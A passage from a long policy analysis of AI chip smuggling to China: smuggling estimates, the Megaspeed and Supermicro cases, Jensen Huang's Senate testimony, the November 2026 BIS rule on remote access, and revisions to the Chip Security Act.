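| 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 and 2025 combined is 466,000 chips. This is probably the source of a figure CSET has used. Tavenner wrote in October 2026 that, by one unnamed estimate, smugglers had brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in those two years. Later in the interview, Feldgoise mentions the models by Epoch AI and CNAS. ChinaTalk's two-year total of 452,000 would also fit, but it is in H100-equivalents, which count a newer, faster chip as more than one. Tavenner wrote of chips, so Epoch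 AI's figure is the better match.

The three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure for 2024 forward, and Epoch AI took half of its method from CNAS and thanks both Grunewald and Fist for their comments. The only substantially new evidence is Epoch AI's estimate from indictments and investigations, which alone gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents over the two years, compared with 700,000 from the vendor side. It is moderately reassuring that two rough methods agree to within a third, although the estimate from indictments and investigations depends on a guess about detection and the vendor estimate on a guess about large sellers.

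Estimates of smuggling's share of China's computing power differ more. Epoch AI's combined median of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is roughly a third of its estimate for China's total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's supply at about 2.8 million, which would make its own smuggling figure about 16 percent of the total. Much of the difference arises because ChinaTalk includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

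Customs records provide a check that is independent of vendor counts. Juniewicz's analysis for Epoch AI, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $30,000 to $50,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 64,000 to 107,000 chips, a large flow through one country. Such gaps can also have innocent causes, for example when goods pass through a third port and the two governments classify the shipment differently.

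### Prosecutions and Megaspeed

When CNAS published its paper, most of the evidence for large-scale smuggling came from journalists. By late 2026, prosecutors in the United States and Singapore had brought several cases. Epoch AI added up the allegations for 2024 and 2025 and got about 157,000 chips. Roughly 80,000 come from the Supermicro case and 50,000 from Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. The other ten cases total fewer than 30,000 chips.

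Those totals mix proven and unproven claims. Hsu's company, Hao Global, bought more than 7,000 chips, but Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 that the plea agreement indicates reached China. In the Supermicro case, the indictment specifically alleges that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch AI assumes the full amount was between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion, because prosecutors also allege that most of the front company's orders went there.

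Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, identifies the recipient in that case as a Bangkok firm called OBON. He notes that $2.5 billion of servers would need over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred. Grunewald co-wrote the CNAS estimate, so he has an interest in its being right, but here he relies mainly on reporting by Bloomberg and others.

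Megaspeed is the most informative case for the CNAS model. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal at the time. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and could find only about 86,000 of the chips.

Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the 50,000 missing chips, but it did not say how many it had found there. Nvidia also told officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, two of which said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. So 50,000 is the most that this audit suggests reached China, and the true number could be zero.

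If the suspicions are correct, Megaspeed looks like route two. It ran a real rental business, bought tens of thousands of chips a year, and may have diverted up to 37 percent of them, just below the model's range of 40 to 99 percent. OBON also received servers in bulk. Grunewald and Fist had given only a 20 percent chance that smugglers were using large cloud fronts as well as small shell companies in 2024. They probably underestimated the bulk buyers, though much of the alleged volume dates from 2025 and so doesn't show that they were wrong about 2024. Their weights followed press coverage, and in 2024 journalists had mostly found brokers.

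Grunewald also cites a report in The Information that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China. This is harder to assess than the other evidence because it comes from two people who know Huang, and it is unclear how many of these chips overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases. If the report is accurate, one network would account for half of Epoch AI's two-year total.

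C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, also looked into the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer under American scrutiny. It identified university purchases as another way restricted Nvidia chips reach China.

### From "no evidence" to an admission

Nvidia's account has changed more than any of the estimates. In May 2025, a month before the CNAS paper, Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. As late as November 2026 he said that Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips.

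On 3 December 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." This was the first time he had publicly acknowledged it, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The committee had called him amid reports about his relationship with Alice Huang, whom American officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that he had not believed she had such ties, had never given her confidential information, and had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

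Huang testified that he learned in 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed was sending chips to China. An investigation is not proof, but his knowledge of it makes his May 2025 statement that there was no evidence at all hard to defend. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal list of companies it would not sell to. At the hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of repeatedly lying to the public and to investors (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules and cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain.

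The admission supports Grunewald and Fist's claim that smuggling was occurring, which was the main point in dispute in 2025, but it is not evidence for the estimate of 140,000 chips. In the Council on Foreign Relations article *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Chris McGuire wrote that the most important aim of the hearings was to learn how many chips had gone to China, and that Huang "could not, or would not" provide the number.

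### Making sellers check and report

Most of Grunewald and Fist's six recommendations are ways to get better information. BIS can punish smugglers or cut off their suppliers once it knows who they are, but in 2025 it mostly didn't know.

Grunewald and Fist first asked chip companies and their distributors to check customers more thoroughly. Some companies already went beyond the legal minimum to stop chips reaching Russia by verifying addresses, banning resale by contract, auditing distributors' sales and letting employees report suspicions anonymously. Grunewald and Fist wanted Nvidia to adopt a detailed plan for AI chips, require the same of every firm that resells its products, and refuse to supply those that wouldn't comply. Companies would share their plans confidentially with BIS and congressional committees, and BIS would periodically check that the companies were following them.

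Nvidia could easily afford this, having earned $30 billion in its 2024 fiscal year. Demand in the United States was also strong enough that Nvidia could sell any chips it withheld from a doubtful buyer to someone else. But the plan is voluntary, and Grunewald and Fist themselves argue that the law rewards companies for knowing as little as possible.

Megaspeed is an example of what better checks might have caught. Citing the New York Times, CFR reports that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership moved to a new Singaporean company. Megaspeed had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. The case also shows why the rules have to cover resellers. After Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, it reportedly kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers.

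The second recommendation is compulsory reporting, for which Grunewald and Fist drafted a rule modelled on an existing one for thermal cameras. Owners would have to notify BIS when more than 100 controlled items change owner or location within three months and a foreign place or company is involved. The report would list each item's serial number, the new owner, the operator of the new site and the dates, and BIS would keep the reports in a database. The proposal is a simpler version of the 2023 registry, without the random inspections, and they thought BIS could introduce it without new money or legal powers.

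In the Malaysian case, the seller would have had to report that 2,400 H100s were going to an obscure company. The smuggler would not have reported the onward shipment to China, but BIS would have had a name, an address and a list of serial numbers to start from. That information might have come too late, because the chips left Malaysia within weeks and the draft gives owners until the end of the following month to report. BIS could learn of a 1 March sale as late as 30 April.

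Much smuggling could go unreported under the threshold. A vendor that sells 200 chips a year, the average in press reports, sells only about 50 a quarter. The draft also counts "items" in a category that covers computers and circuit boards containing AI chips, without specifying whether an eight-chip server is one item or eight. If a server counts as one item, a smuggler could move 800 chips a quarter without a report. The rule also would not cover a sale between two American companies inside the United States, so it apparently would not have covered Lenovo's sale to Hsu.

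Location verification, the third recommendation, would partly make up for this, because it doesn't depend on the smuggler filing a form. Grunewald and Fist proposed that Nvidia add it through a firmware update and ask buyers to prove within a month of shipping that their chips were outside China. If a large batch stopped responding, Nvidia would investigate and inform BIS. They thought BIS could immediately make regular proof of location a condition of some export licences. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require such checks by law.

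### Spies, informers and a larger budget

American intelligence agencies have long tracked drug smugglers and weapons programmes, but in 2025 their cooperation with BIS mostly concerned licence applications. That was little use against AI chip smugglers, who don't apply for licences. Grunewald and Fist proposed that the Director of National Intelligence make export enforcement a top priority for intelligence collection and set up a joint team with the Commerce Department. The team would map smuggling networks, estimate the volume of smuggling and warn BIS of shipments before they left.

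This would probably improve the estimate itself more than any of the other proposals, because intelligence agencies can intercept messages and follow payments that researchers never see. The results might remain secret, though, in which case BIS could act on them but the public would still be relying on the model.

The fifth recommendation was for Congress to set up a programme to pay whistleblowers. Grunewald and Fist modelled it on that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalty that results from a tip. The SEC had paid $2.2 billion to 444 people since 2011. Grunewald and Fist credit its programme with $7 billion to $22 billion in penalties, the range implied by those percentages. Under their proposal, whistleblowers could stay anonymous if they had a lawyer, foreigners would be eligible, and a minimum of $1 million per violation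 would keep trivial reports from overwhelming BIS. Senator Mike Rounds had introduced a bill for such a programme in April 2025.

The law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of a transaction, or $240 million for the Malaysian chip order. At the SEC's reward rates, an employee of the broker or the data centre could have earned $24 million to $72 million for reporting it. Rewards are attractive because smuggling on this scale involves many people, any of whom could report it. But they work only if BIS can collect the penalty, and a Malaysian shell company may have no assets left by the time investigators arrive. The most likely targets for penalties are distributors and server makers with assets in the United States.

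Grunewald and Fist also wanted Congress to allow *qui tam* lawsuits, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps part of the penalty. The Justice Department could take over a case or leave the person to pursue it alone. The False Claims Act already allows such suits against people who defraud the government, and the suits produced about 90 percent of the $2.2 billion recovered under it in fiscal year 2022. The proposal would bring in lawyers whom BIS doesn't have to pay, but it could also lead to some weak cases against companies that had unknowingly sold to smugglers.

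Lastly, they asked Congress to raise BIS's yearly budget by 64 percent, from $191 million to $313 million. They said the White House had requested that amount for fiscal year 2026, but their endnote cites the fiscal year 2025 budget document. Enforcement got only about $55 million, an amount that had been falling for years when adjusted for inflation. BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and as of May 2024 reportedly only two Mandarin speakers on its own staff.

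Grunewald and Fist calculated that smugglers could spend more than fifteen times as much as BIS. They assumed 100,000 chips a year at $30,000 each and a 30 percent markup, which makes $900 million. This is gross profit, before shipping, brokers or bribes, and it depends on the same uncertain count of chips. With 15,000 chips, the figure would be $135 million, still more than twice BIS's enforcement budget, so the case for more money holds even if the estimate is far too high.

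Their claim that the increase would pay for itself is weaker. The extra $122 million equals the maximum penalty on about 2,100 H100s, or less than 2 percent of the chips they thought smugglers had moved in 2024. BIS has collected on that scale before, when the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million over sales to Huawei. But Seagate was a large company that had sold openly and could pay. New investigators also take time to train, and BIS was still short of staff in 2026. CSET's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg article on how staff shortages could slow legal exports of AI chips as well.

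## The Commerce Department's response, 2024 to 2026

The executive branch could have carried out four of the six recommendations in the June 2025 smuggling paper without an act of Congress. It changed its chip policy several times between 2024 and 2026, and some of the changes resembled CNAS proposals while others went directly against them.

| Date | Action | Nearest CNAS proposal | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
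| Autumn 2024 | Advance approval for data centres abroad | Review each large buyer once (2023) | Close |
| January 2025 | Diffusion rule, dropped in May 2025 | Country groups based on diversion risk (2024) | Partial |
| May 2025 | List of warning signs for sellers | Stricter customer checks (June 2025) | Close, but came first |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan on location checks and intelligence | Location verification (2024), intelligence work (June 2025) | Close, but not binding |
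| July and August 2025 | H20 sales to China resume | None | Opposed |
| December 2025 | H200 sales to China approved | None | Opposed |
| November 2026 | Licences for five more countries and for large-scale remote access | Country groups (2024), licences for large orders (2023) | Close on countries, awkward on renting |

A resemblance between CNAS's proposals and the Commerce Department's rules is weak evidence of influence, because officials, companies and several think tanks were discussing the same few ideas. Dates, citations and accounts of who wrote a rule are better evidence.

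### Approved buyers and the diffusion rule

In the autumn of 2024 BIS opened its "validated end-user" programme to data centres abroad. An operator that passed one review could then import AI chips without a separate licence for each order. Fist and Grunewald had suggested much the same thing in October 2023. BIS had run the programme for other goods since 2007, so it already knew of this option without their suggestion.

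The Biden administration's last big chip rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, was far more ambitious. BIS published it on 15 January 2025. It would have required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere. The rule largely exempted 18 close allies and continued to block exports to China and other arms-embargoed countries. Most other countries got a cap of roughly 50,000 H100s each through 2027. A single buyer could import about 1,700 H100s a year without counting toward its country's cap.

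CNAS researchers had asked BIS in February 2024 for country groups that reflected the risk of diversion. The diffusion rule sorted countries into groups, but mostly by how close their relations with the United States were, so it put Switzerland and Malaysia in the same group. Smugglers could also have exploited the allowance for small orders. The Malaysian order of 2,400 H100s was over the limit, but the broker could have split it between two shell companies.

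BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A client briefing from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), attributes the decision to protests from industry and allied governments. In a July report, Egan called the caps unprecedented and warned that relying too much on restrictions could push allies towards other suppliers. The report came out two months after the announcement, so it can't have caused the decision. BIS did not formally remove the rule until November 2026, which left companies unsure for 18 months which parts of it still applied.

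### Warning signs and location checks

BIS published guidance on how sellers could recognise diversion on the same day it abandoned the diffusion rule. The warning signs included a customer founded after the October 2022 controls and a data centre that could not show it had the power and cooling for the chips. BIS also told sellers to check who owned the buyer.

Checking the company's founding date would have helped with the Malaysian order, because the broker could give a new shell company a website and an address but not an earlier founding date. A patient smuggler could still pass that check by buying an old company. Checking the data centre's power supply would have found nothing wrong, because the data centre was real.

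The guidance did not require sellers to report anything, but it makes it harder for a company to plead ignorance afterwards. This partly addresses Grunewald and Fist's complaint that the law rewards sellers for knowing little. BIS issued the guidance four weeks before their paper came out, so the paper did not prompt it.

The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, recommended that the government "explore" using location verification features on advanced chips to make sure they are not in countries of concern. It also recommended that Commerce lead a new effort with intelligence officials to enforce chip controls, and that the government inspect more buyers in high-risk countries where BIS has no officer.

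CNAS had published versions of all three ideas, and the plan comes closer to CNAS's programme than any other executive-branch document. The plan does not credit anyone for the ideas. CNAS is a plausible source, but so are IAPS and the members of Congress who had introduced the Chip Security Act in May. The White House had also asked the public for suggestions and received more than 10,000 responses.

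Some of the borrowing went from the White House to CNAS. Egan opens her introduction with a letter from President Trump to Michael Kratsios, his science and technology adviser. She quotes Kratsios on the duty to "promote" American technology as well as protect it, then calls her own strategy "protect and promote". When a CNAS report and a White House plan share phrases, CNAS may well have taken them from the White House.

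The plan did not commit anyone to requiring location checks. Kratsios told Bloomberg in August 2025 that officials were discussing software or physical changes to chips that would make them easier to locate. The same month, Reuters reported that American authorities had been hiding tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers, an older method that does not rely on the chip itself. In May 2026, CNAS was still calling for a law to require location verification. Morrison Foerster does not list such a requirement among the changes in the November 2026 rule, and the tracking requirement that Nvidia announced that month was the company's own.

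### From the H20 to the H200

US policy on legal sales to China moved away from CNAS's position. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that its H20 chip needed a licence, which stopped the sales. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from the chip. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a podcast with the RAND researcher Lennart Heim and the historian Chris Miller, treated the payment as an export fee.

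In December 2025 the government went further and let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved buyers in China. Unlike the H20, the H200 was far above the control limits. A speaker at a CFR briefing said the H200 was six times better than the best chip China could then get, and did not expect China to make anything as good for two years.

The January 2024 CNAS report had suggested easing sales to some lower-risk Chinese customers in return for security features on the chips. In these deals, the government instead asked for a share of revenue, 15 percent for the H20 and 25 percent for the H200. Chip makers therefore learned they could regain access to China without building any of the hardware CNAS wanted.

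### The case for selling

Officials and Nvidia mainly argued that sales would keep China dependent on American technology. Programs written for Nvidia's chips need substantial rewriting to run on Huawei's. If Chinese developers keep buying Nvidia's chips, they will keep writing programs for them, and Huawei will have fewer customers to fund its next chip. Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that he wanted Chinese developers to keep using American technology.

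Jensen Huang argued that the controls had already backfired. He said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in four years and that the controls had spurred Chinese competitors to develop faster. Sales to China also bring in money that Nvidia can spend on research.

This argument has some merit, since Chinese developers clearly prefer American chips. But Lutnick's reassurance about the H20 did not apply to the H200, which was the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation.

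Chinese developers may also have less say in the matter than their government. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), H200 sales help Chinese companies train advanced models in the short term but do not appear to have changed China's push for its own chips. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025), a guest commentary, calls the policy a bet that hardware sales will lead to software loyalty and likens it to the strategy behind 5G networks. The argument is hard to settle because nobody can observe how fast Huawei would have grown if the sales had never been restricted or never resumed.

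### Renting instead of selling

In RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025), which CNAS republished on 15 August, Egan and Heim criticised the 15 percent deal for giving up leverage. They proposed that Chinese companies rent access to American chips over the internet, from data centres outside China, which would keep the revenue without giving up the chips.

Once Nvidia has shipped a chip to China, the United States can't recall it. A rented chip stays with its owner, who can see how much computing power each customer uses and can cut off a customer if relations worsen or the customer breaks the terms. Renting also gives Chinese companies what they need for now, so they have less reason to turn to Huawei. Officials claimed the same benefit for selling chips. Renting may also do more than selling would to keep the chips away from the Chinese military, because a weapons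 laboratory would probably be reluctant to run its work on a machine that an American company controls.

The main weakness of renting out chips is that a company owns any model it trains on them and can copy that model to China. Cutting off the company's access afterwards lets the United States limit its future computing but will not undo the transfer.

The proposal also works much better if Microsoft owns the rented chips than if an obscure Singaporean company does. A smuggler can use a chip rental business as cover, and Megaspeed was in that business too.

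### The shortage argument

By May 2026 James Sanders, Egan and Rory Madigan had made a different argument against sales for the CNAS program, that American companies couldn't get enough chips themselves. Their paper, CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), credits Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy. It is the clearest case of the funder paying, under its new name, for work that criticised current export policy.

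TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, reported in November 2025 that demand was about three times what it could produce. A new factory takes two to four years to build. Memory was also in short supply, because the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need uses three to four times as much manufacturing capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, and makers had cut their investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money. One sign of the shortage was that an H100 cost more to rent in 2026 than several years earlier, although chips normally become cheaper to rent as they age.

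CNAS concluded that every chip exported to China is one fewer for American companies and their allies. It also applied the argument to older chips like the H200, because they use the same factories, memory and packaging as newer ones. Its best example is from March 2026, when Nvidia moved capacity at TSMC from the H200 to its newer Vera Rubin chips because regulatory uncertainty had stalled H200 sales to China. OpenAI, Google and others had placed firm orders for the Vera Rubin chips.

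The argument applies directly to a BIS rule that requires exporters selling H200s in China to certify that the sales won't divert capacity from the American market. According to the paper, it is doubtful that any company could credibly certify this, because all AI chips draw on the same supply. That criticism seems fair, though "one fewer" is a little too exact. TSMC makes the H200 on an older process than Vera Rubin, so cancelling one H200 does not free the parts for exactly one of the newer chips.

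The argument also depends on the shortage continuing. The paper forecasts that it will last at least through the end of 2026, and TSMC's chief executive expected supply to catch up in 2027. If it does, the shortage will become a weaker reason to block sales, though the security reasons will remain.

It is also a problem for the renting proposal, which Egan had co-written nine months earlier. A chip that serves Alibaba from a data centre in Malaysia is no more available to an American company than one in Shanghai. CNAS argues that extra chips in China indirectly help harmful users by freeing up other computing power, and rented chips would do the same. Egan could point out that the owner of a rented chip can give it to an American customer when the contract ends. That makes renting less harmful than selling during a shortage, but no longer much of an opportunity.

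CNAS wants to expand sales to allies, although the same reasoning might seem to count against such sales. It argues that most chip exports go to data centres that American firms are building abroad, so the computing power remains under American control.

### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule on chip exports and remote access. The rule is 132 pages long, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. It took effect three days later as an "interim final rule", which let BIS skip the usual public comment beforehand and take comments for 60 days afterwards.

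The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS describes these countries as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Buyers with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt if the seller reports the sales. The rule also requires a licence to move the chips within one of these countries, for example if one Malaysian company resells them to another.

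This closes the gap that the Malaysian broker used, because BIS would now see an application before the chips left. BIS would still have no way to tell if someone sent the chips on to China a few weeks after delivery.

The countries chosen are close to those the CNAS and IAPS researchers had recommended. Grunewald and Aird's 2023 list of ten likely transit countries includes four of the five, all but Brazil. Three others on the list, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, already needed licences under the October 2023 rule. The remaining three are India, the Philippines and Taiwan. The match is unsurprising for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which anyone who followed the Megaspeed and Supermicro cases would have named by late 2026.

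Brazil's inclusion goes against CNAS's advice. Egan had recommended that the United States form a special partnership with Brazil to build closer ties with an emerging technology power.

The rule also relies on threats rather than the training and trade benefits that Fist and Grunewald had wanted to offer transit countries. BIS warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or lose standing in the export control system.

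### What the rule does to renting

Until this rule, Chinese companies could generally rent computing power they were not allowed to buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing cloud computing power was not subject to its export regulations. BIS confirmed that view in 2014. Egan and Heim were therefore defending an existing channel and asking the government to close the other one.

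The rule now requires a licence to send chips to a data centre in any country if it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The rule also applies if the owner takes on such customers after buying the chips. It gives data centres that already had such customers 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS reviews applications case by case.

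"Significant" means more than 12 million units on BIS's performance scale, on which chips were originally controlled at 4,800. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s,

or 95 servers with eight chips each. By the estimates in CNAS's February 2024 comment, that is too few to train a leading general-purpose model but enough for a specialised one. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as a unit. A Chinese company could apparently still rent several hundred chips from each of a number of unconnected data centres, though that makes it harder to train one large model.

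Online shops and social media companies can keep using American chips for the systems that recommend products and posts. BIS considers these systems harmless, but an operator may find it hard to tell what a customer is running. Writing in May about a bill on the same subject, Carnegie Endowment (2026) had warned that cloud controls would depend on their scope, on how robustly the government could enforce them, and on difficult questions of definition.

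The combined result is nearly the reverse of what Egan and Heim proposed. By late 2026 the government allowed licensed sales of the H200 to China, which end US control over the chips, and had put new restrictions on renting, which lets the United States keep some control. The rule does not ban renting. If BIS granted licences freely to trustworthy cloud companies and refused them to firms like Megaspeed, the rule could produce a supervised version of what Egan and Heim wanted. The rule covers exports and transfers abroad, so it appears not to affect Chinese customers who rent chips inside the United States, the arrangement that would give Washington the most control.

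### Who wrote it

In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS took the unusual step of describing its own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. (A presidential order now requires agencies to call AI "super intelligence.") *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) cites a CFR fellow who said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

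The rule came out in November, days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his ties to Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) noted that many lawmakers had long seen cloud computing as a loophole, and that the House had already passed a bill to close it. Officials can't have drafted 132 pages in a few days, and Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited", so the scandal probably explains the rule's timing better than its contents.

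The rule is harder to trace to CNAS because the CNAS researchers had addressed their comments and recommendations largely to BIS, and other officials wrote the text. BIS's summary of the rule gives its reasons without citing any outside study.

Contacts between CNAS and the government are easier to find than evidence that officials relied on its work. Fist and Grunewald consulted export control experts in government for their 2023 paper, but in that case the officials were informing CNAS. David Feith, a former adjunct senior fellow at CNAS, oversaw technology policy at the National Security Council in the first months of Trump's second term and left in April 2025. His fellowship was in CNAS's Indo-Pacific program, and he did not write the chip reports. CSET had a more direct link under Biden through Saif Khan, who had researched semiconductors there, worked on technology at the National Security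 Council and then advised the Commerce secretary. If Open Philanthropy's funding influenced chip policy through people who moved into government, it more likely did so through CSET than through CNAS.

### Reports, intelligence and staff

BIS has not adopted the reporting rule that Grunewald and Fist drafted for large resales and transfers, but the November 2026 rule contains a narrower version. Stan describes monthly reports as the condition for exempting American-owned buyers in the five countries, who are probably the least likely to smuggle. For everyone else there, BIS learns about a sale from the licence application, which is more useful than a report because it comes before the chips ship. Neither requirement covers a sale inside the United States like the one Lenovo made to Hsu.

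The AI Action Plan's recommendation on intelligence is close to Grunewald and Fist's proposal for a joint team with Commerce. The plan gave no deadline or budget. If such a team is at work, its results are not public, so nobody outside the government can compare them with the estimate of 140,000 chips.

The new licences will add a lot of work for an agency that was already short of staff. BIS must now review sales to five more countries, including two of the main data-centre markets in Southeast Asia, and judge which cloud companies can be trusted with Chinese customers. Its announcement of the rule mentions no extra staff or money. The Institute for Security and Technology had pointed out in February 2026 that controls on remote access shift the job from stopping particular shipments to supervising how companies use computing power over time. Unlike a shipment, which needs only one decision,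 a data centre needs repeated checks because its customers can change every month.

Slow reviews would also hurt the legal exports that Egan wants to promote. A Malaysian cloud company that waits a year for a licence may buy from Huawei instead. The same staff shortage makes BIS less likely to catch the next shell company.

### The Senate calls Lutnick

Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List in November 2026, more than a year after Nvidia stopped selling to it. According to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Dec. 10 on Nvidia Chip Export Case* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four other parts of the government, including his own department and the State Department, had supported the listing for months. If that is right, Commerce was the holdout, which may also be why Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule themselves.

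Lutnick agreed in mid-November to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December but then withdrew. On 1 December the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, called the refusal "troubling and potentially telling" and threatened to compel him to appear. ChinaTechNews' *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Testify on Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Scott also issued orders to preserve documents about Nvidia, Megaspeed and Supermicro. Late that day a White House official said that Lutnick would testify after all.

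Stanciuc (2026), in *Lutnick looks forward to 'clearing the air' on Nvidia on 17 December*, reported that the committee had arranged a sworn, transcribed interview with Lutnick, which CNBC expected to take place behind closed doors. A day later, on 3 December, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced that he had voluntarily agreed to answer the committee's questions at a public hearing on 17 December.

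Senators want to know how Lutnick's department oversaw Nvidia's exports and what it did about the risk of diversion. House Democrats are separately examining whether the interests of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm he used to run and his sons now lead, affected his decisions on chips. A Commerce spokesperson said Lutnick looked forward to "clearing the air", and Trump has backed him.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has asked for her committee and the Banking Committee to question Lutnick together on the 17th (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Requests Senate Banking & Commerce Committees Jointly Convene Public Hearing*, 2026). The documents that Scott ordered Commerce to keep could eventually show whose advice on Megaspeed the department took and whose it ignored.

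## Congress's response, 2024 to December 2026

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of checking that exported AI chips have not gone to China or another forbidden destination. In early December 2026 it was close to becoming part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often attach measures to it that might not pass on their own. CNAS researchers also asked Congress for a larger budget for the Bureau of Industry and Security and rewards for whistleblowers, with less success.

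Lawmakers rewrote the Act several times after May 2025.

| Version | Deadline for Commerce to require checks | What the checks must establish | Methods named |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 180 days | The chip's location | None |
| July and August 2025 | One year | The chip's location | Audits, company certifications, timed pings |
| March 2026 | One year | Whether someone has diverted the chip | Audits, timed pings and others |
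| June 2026 | One year, with a report after 210 days and a proposed rule after 270 | Whether someone has diverted the chip | Audits, company attestations, timed pings |

### The bill of May 2025

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* on 8 May 2025 (U.S. Congress, 2025). The House text is dated 13 May (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025). Its main sponsors were Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist.

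The bill would have given Commerce 180 days after enactment to require location verification on controlled AI chips before export. It did not specify a method, and it defined a "chip security mechanism" as any software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism.

Companies with an export licence or similar authorization would also have had to report promptly to BIS if they received credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had a different user or had been tampered with. This requirement would probably not have covered the Malaysian order, because sales to Malaysia did not then need a licence.

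In the bill's second stage, Commerce would spend up to a year studying stronger mechanisms, then have two years to require any it found appropriate. The study would include ways to prevent tampering, "workload verification" (checking what a chip is being used to compute), and ways to change how a chip works if someone has acquired it illegally.

This first text is the closest to CNAS's own programme. It follows the order of the December 2024 paper, which recommended location verification at once and more research on riskier mechanisms. Workload verification was part of the January 2024 report, which proposed that chips supply evidence about training runs. Changing how a smuggled chip works is roughly what that report's operating licence would do.

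Two smaller provisions also resemble earlier CNAS proposals. The bill allowed, but did not require, Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. In 2023, Fist and Grunewald had proposed that BIS run a similar registry. The bill also directed Commerce to recommend looser export rules for chips with good security mechanisms. The January 2024 report had proposed that Commerce promise chip makers looser rules in advance, which would have been a much stronger incentive than a recommendation.

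### The rewriting of July 2025

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July 2025, shows the old wording together with the proposed changes. It is a draft substitute, a new text that would replace the whole bill.

It doubled Commerce's deadline to one year and for the first time listed acceptable methods of establishing a chip's location. The first was periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site. The second was periodic certification by an American company that all its chips were accounted for, provided the company kept continuous and secure control of them. The third was timed pings from a trusted landmark server, the method that CNAS and IAPS researchers had promoted. Commerce could also accept any other method that established location with "significant confidence".

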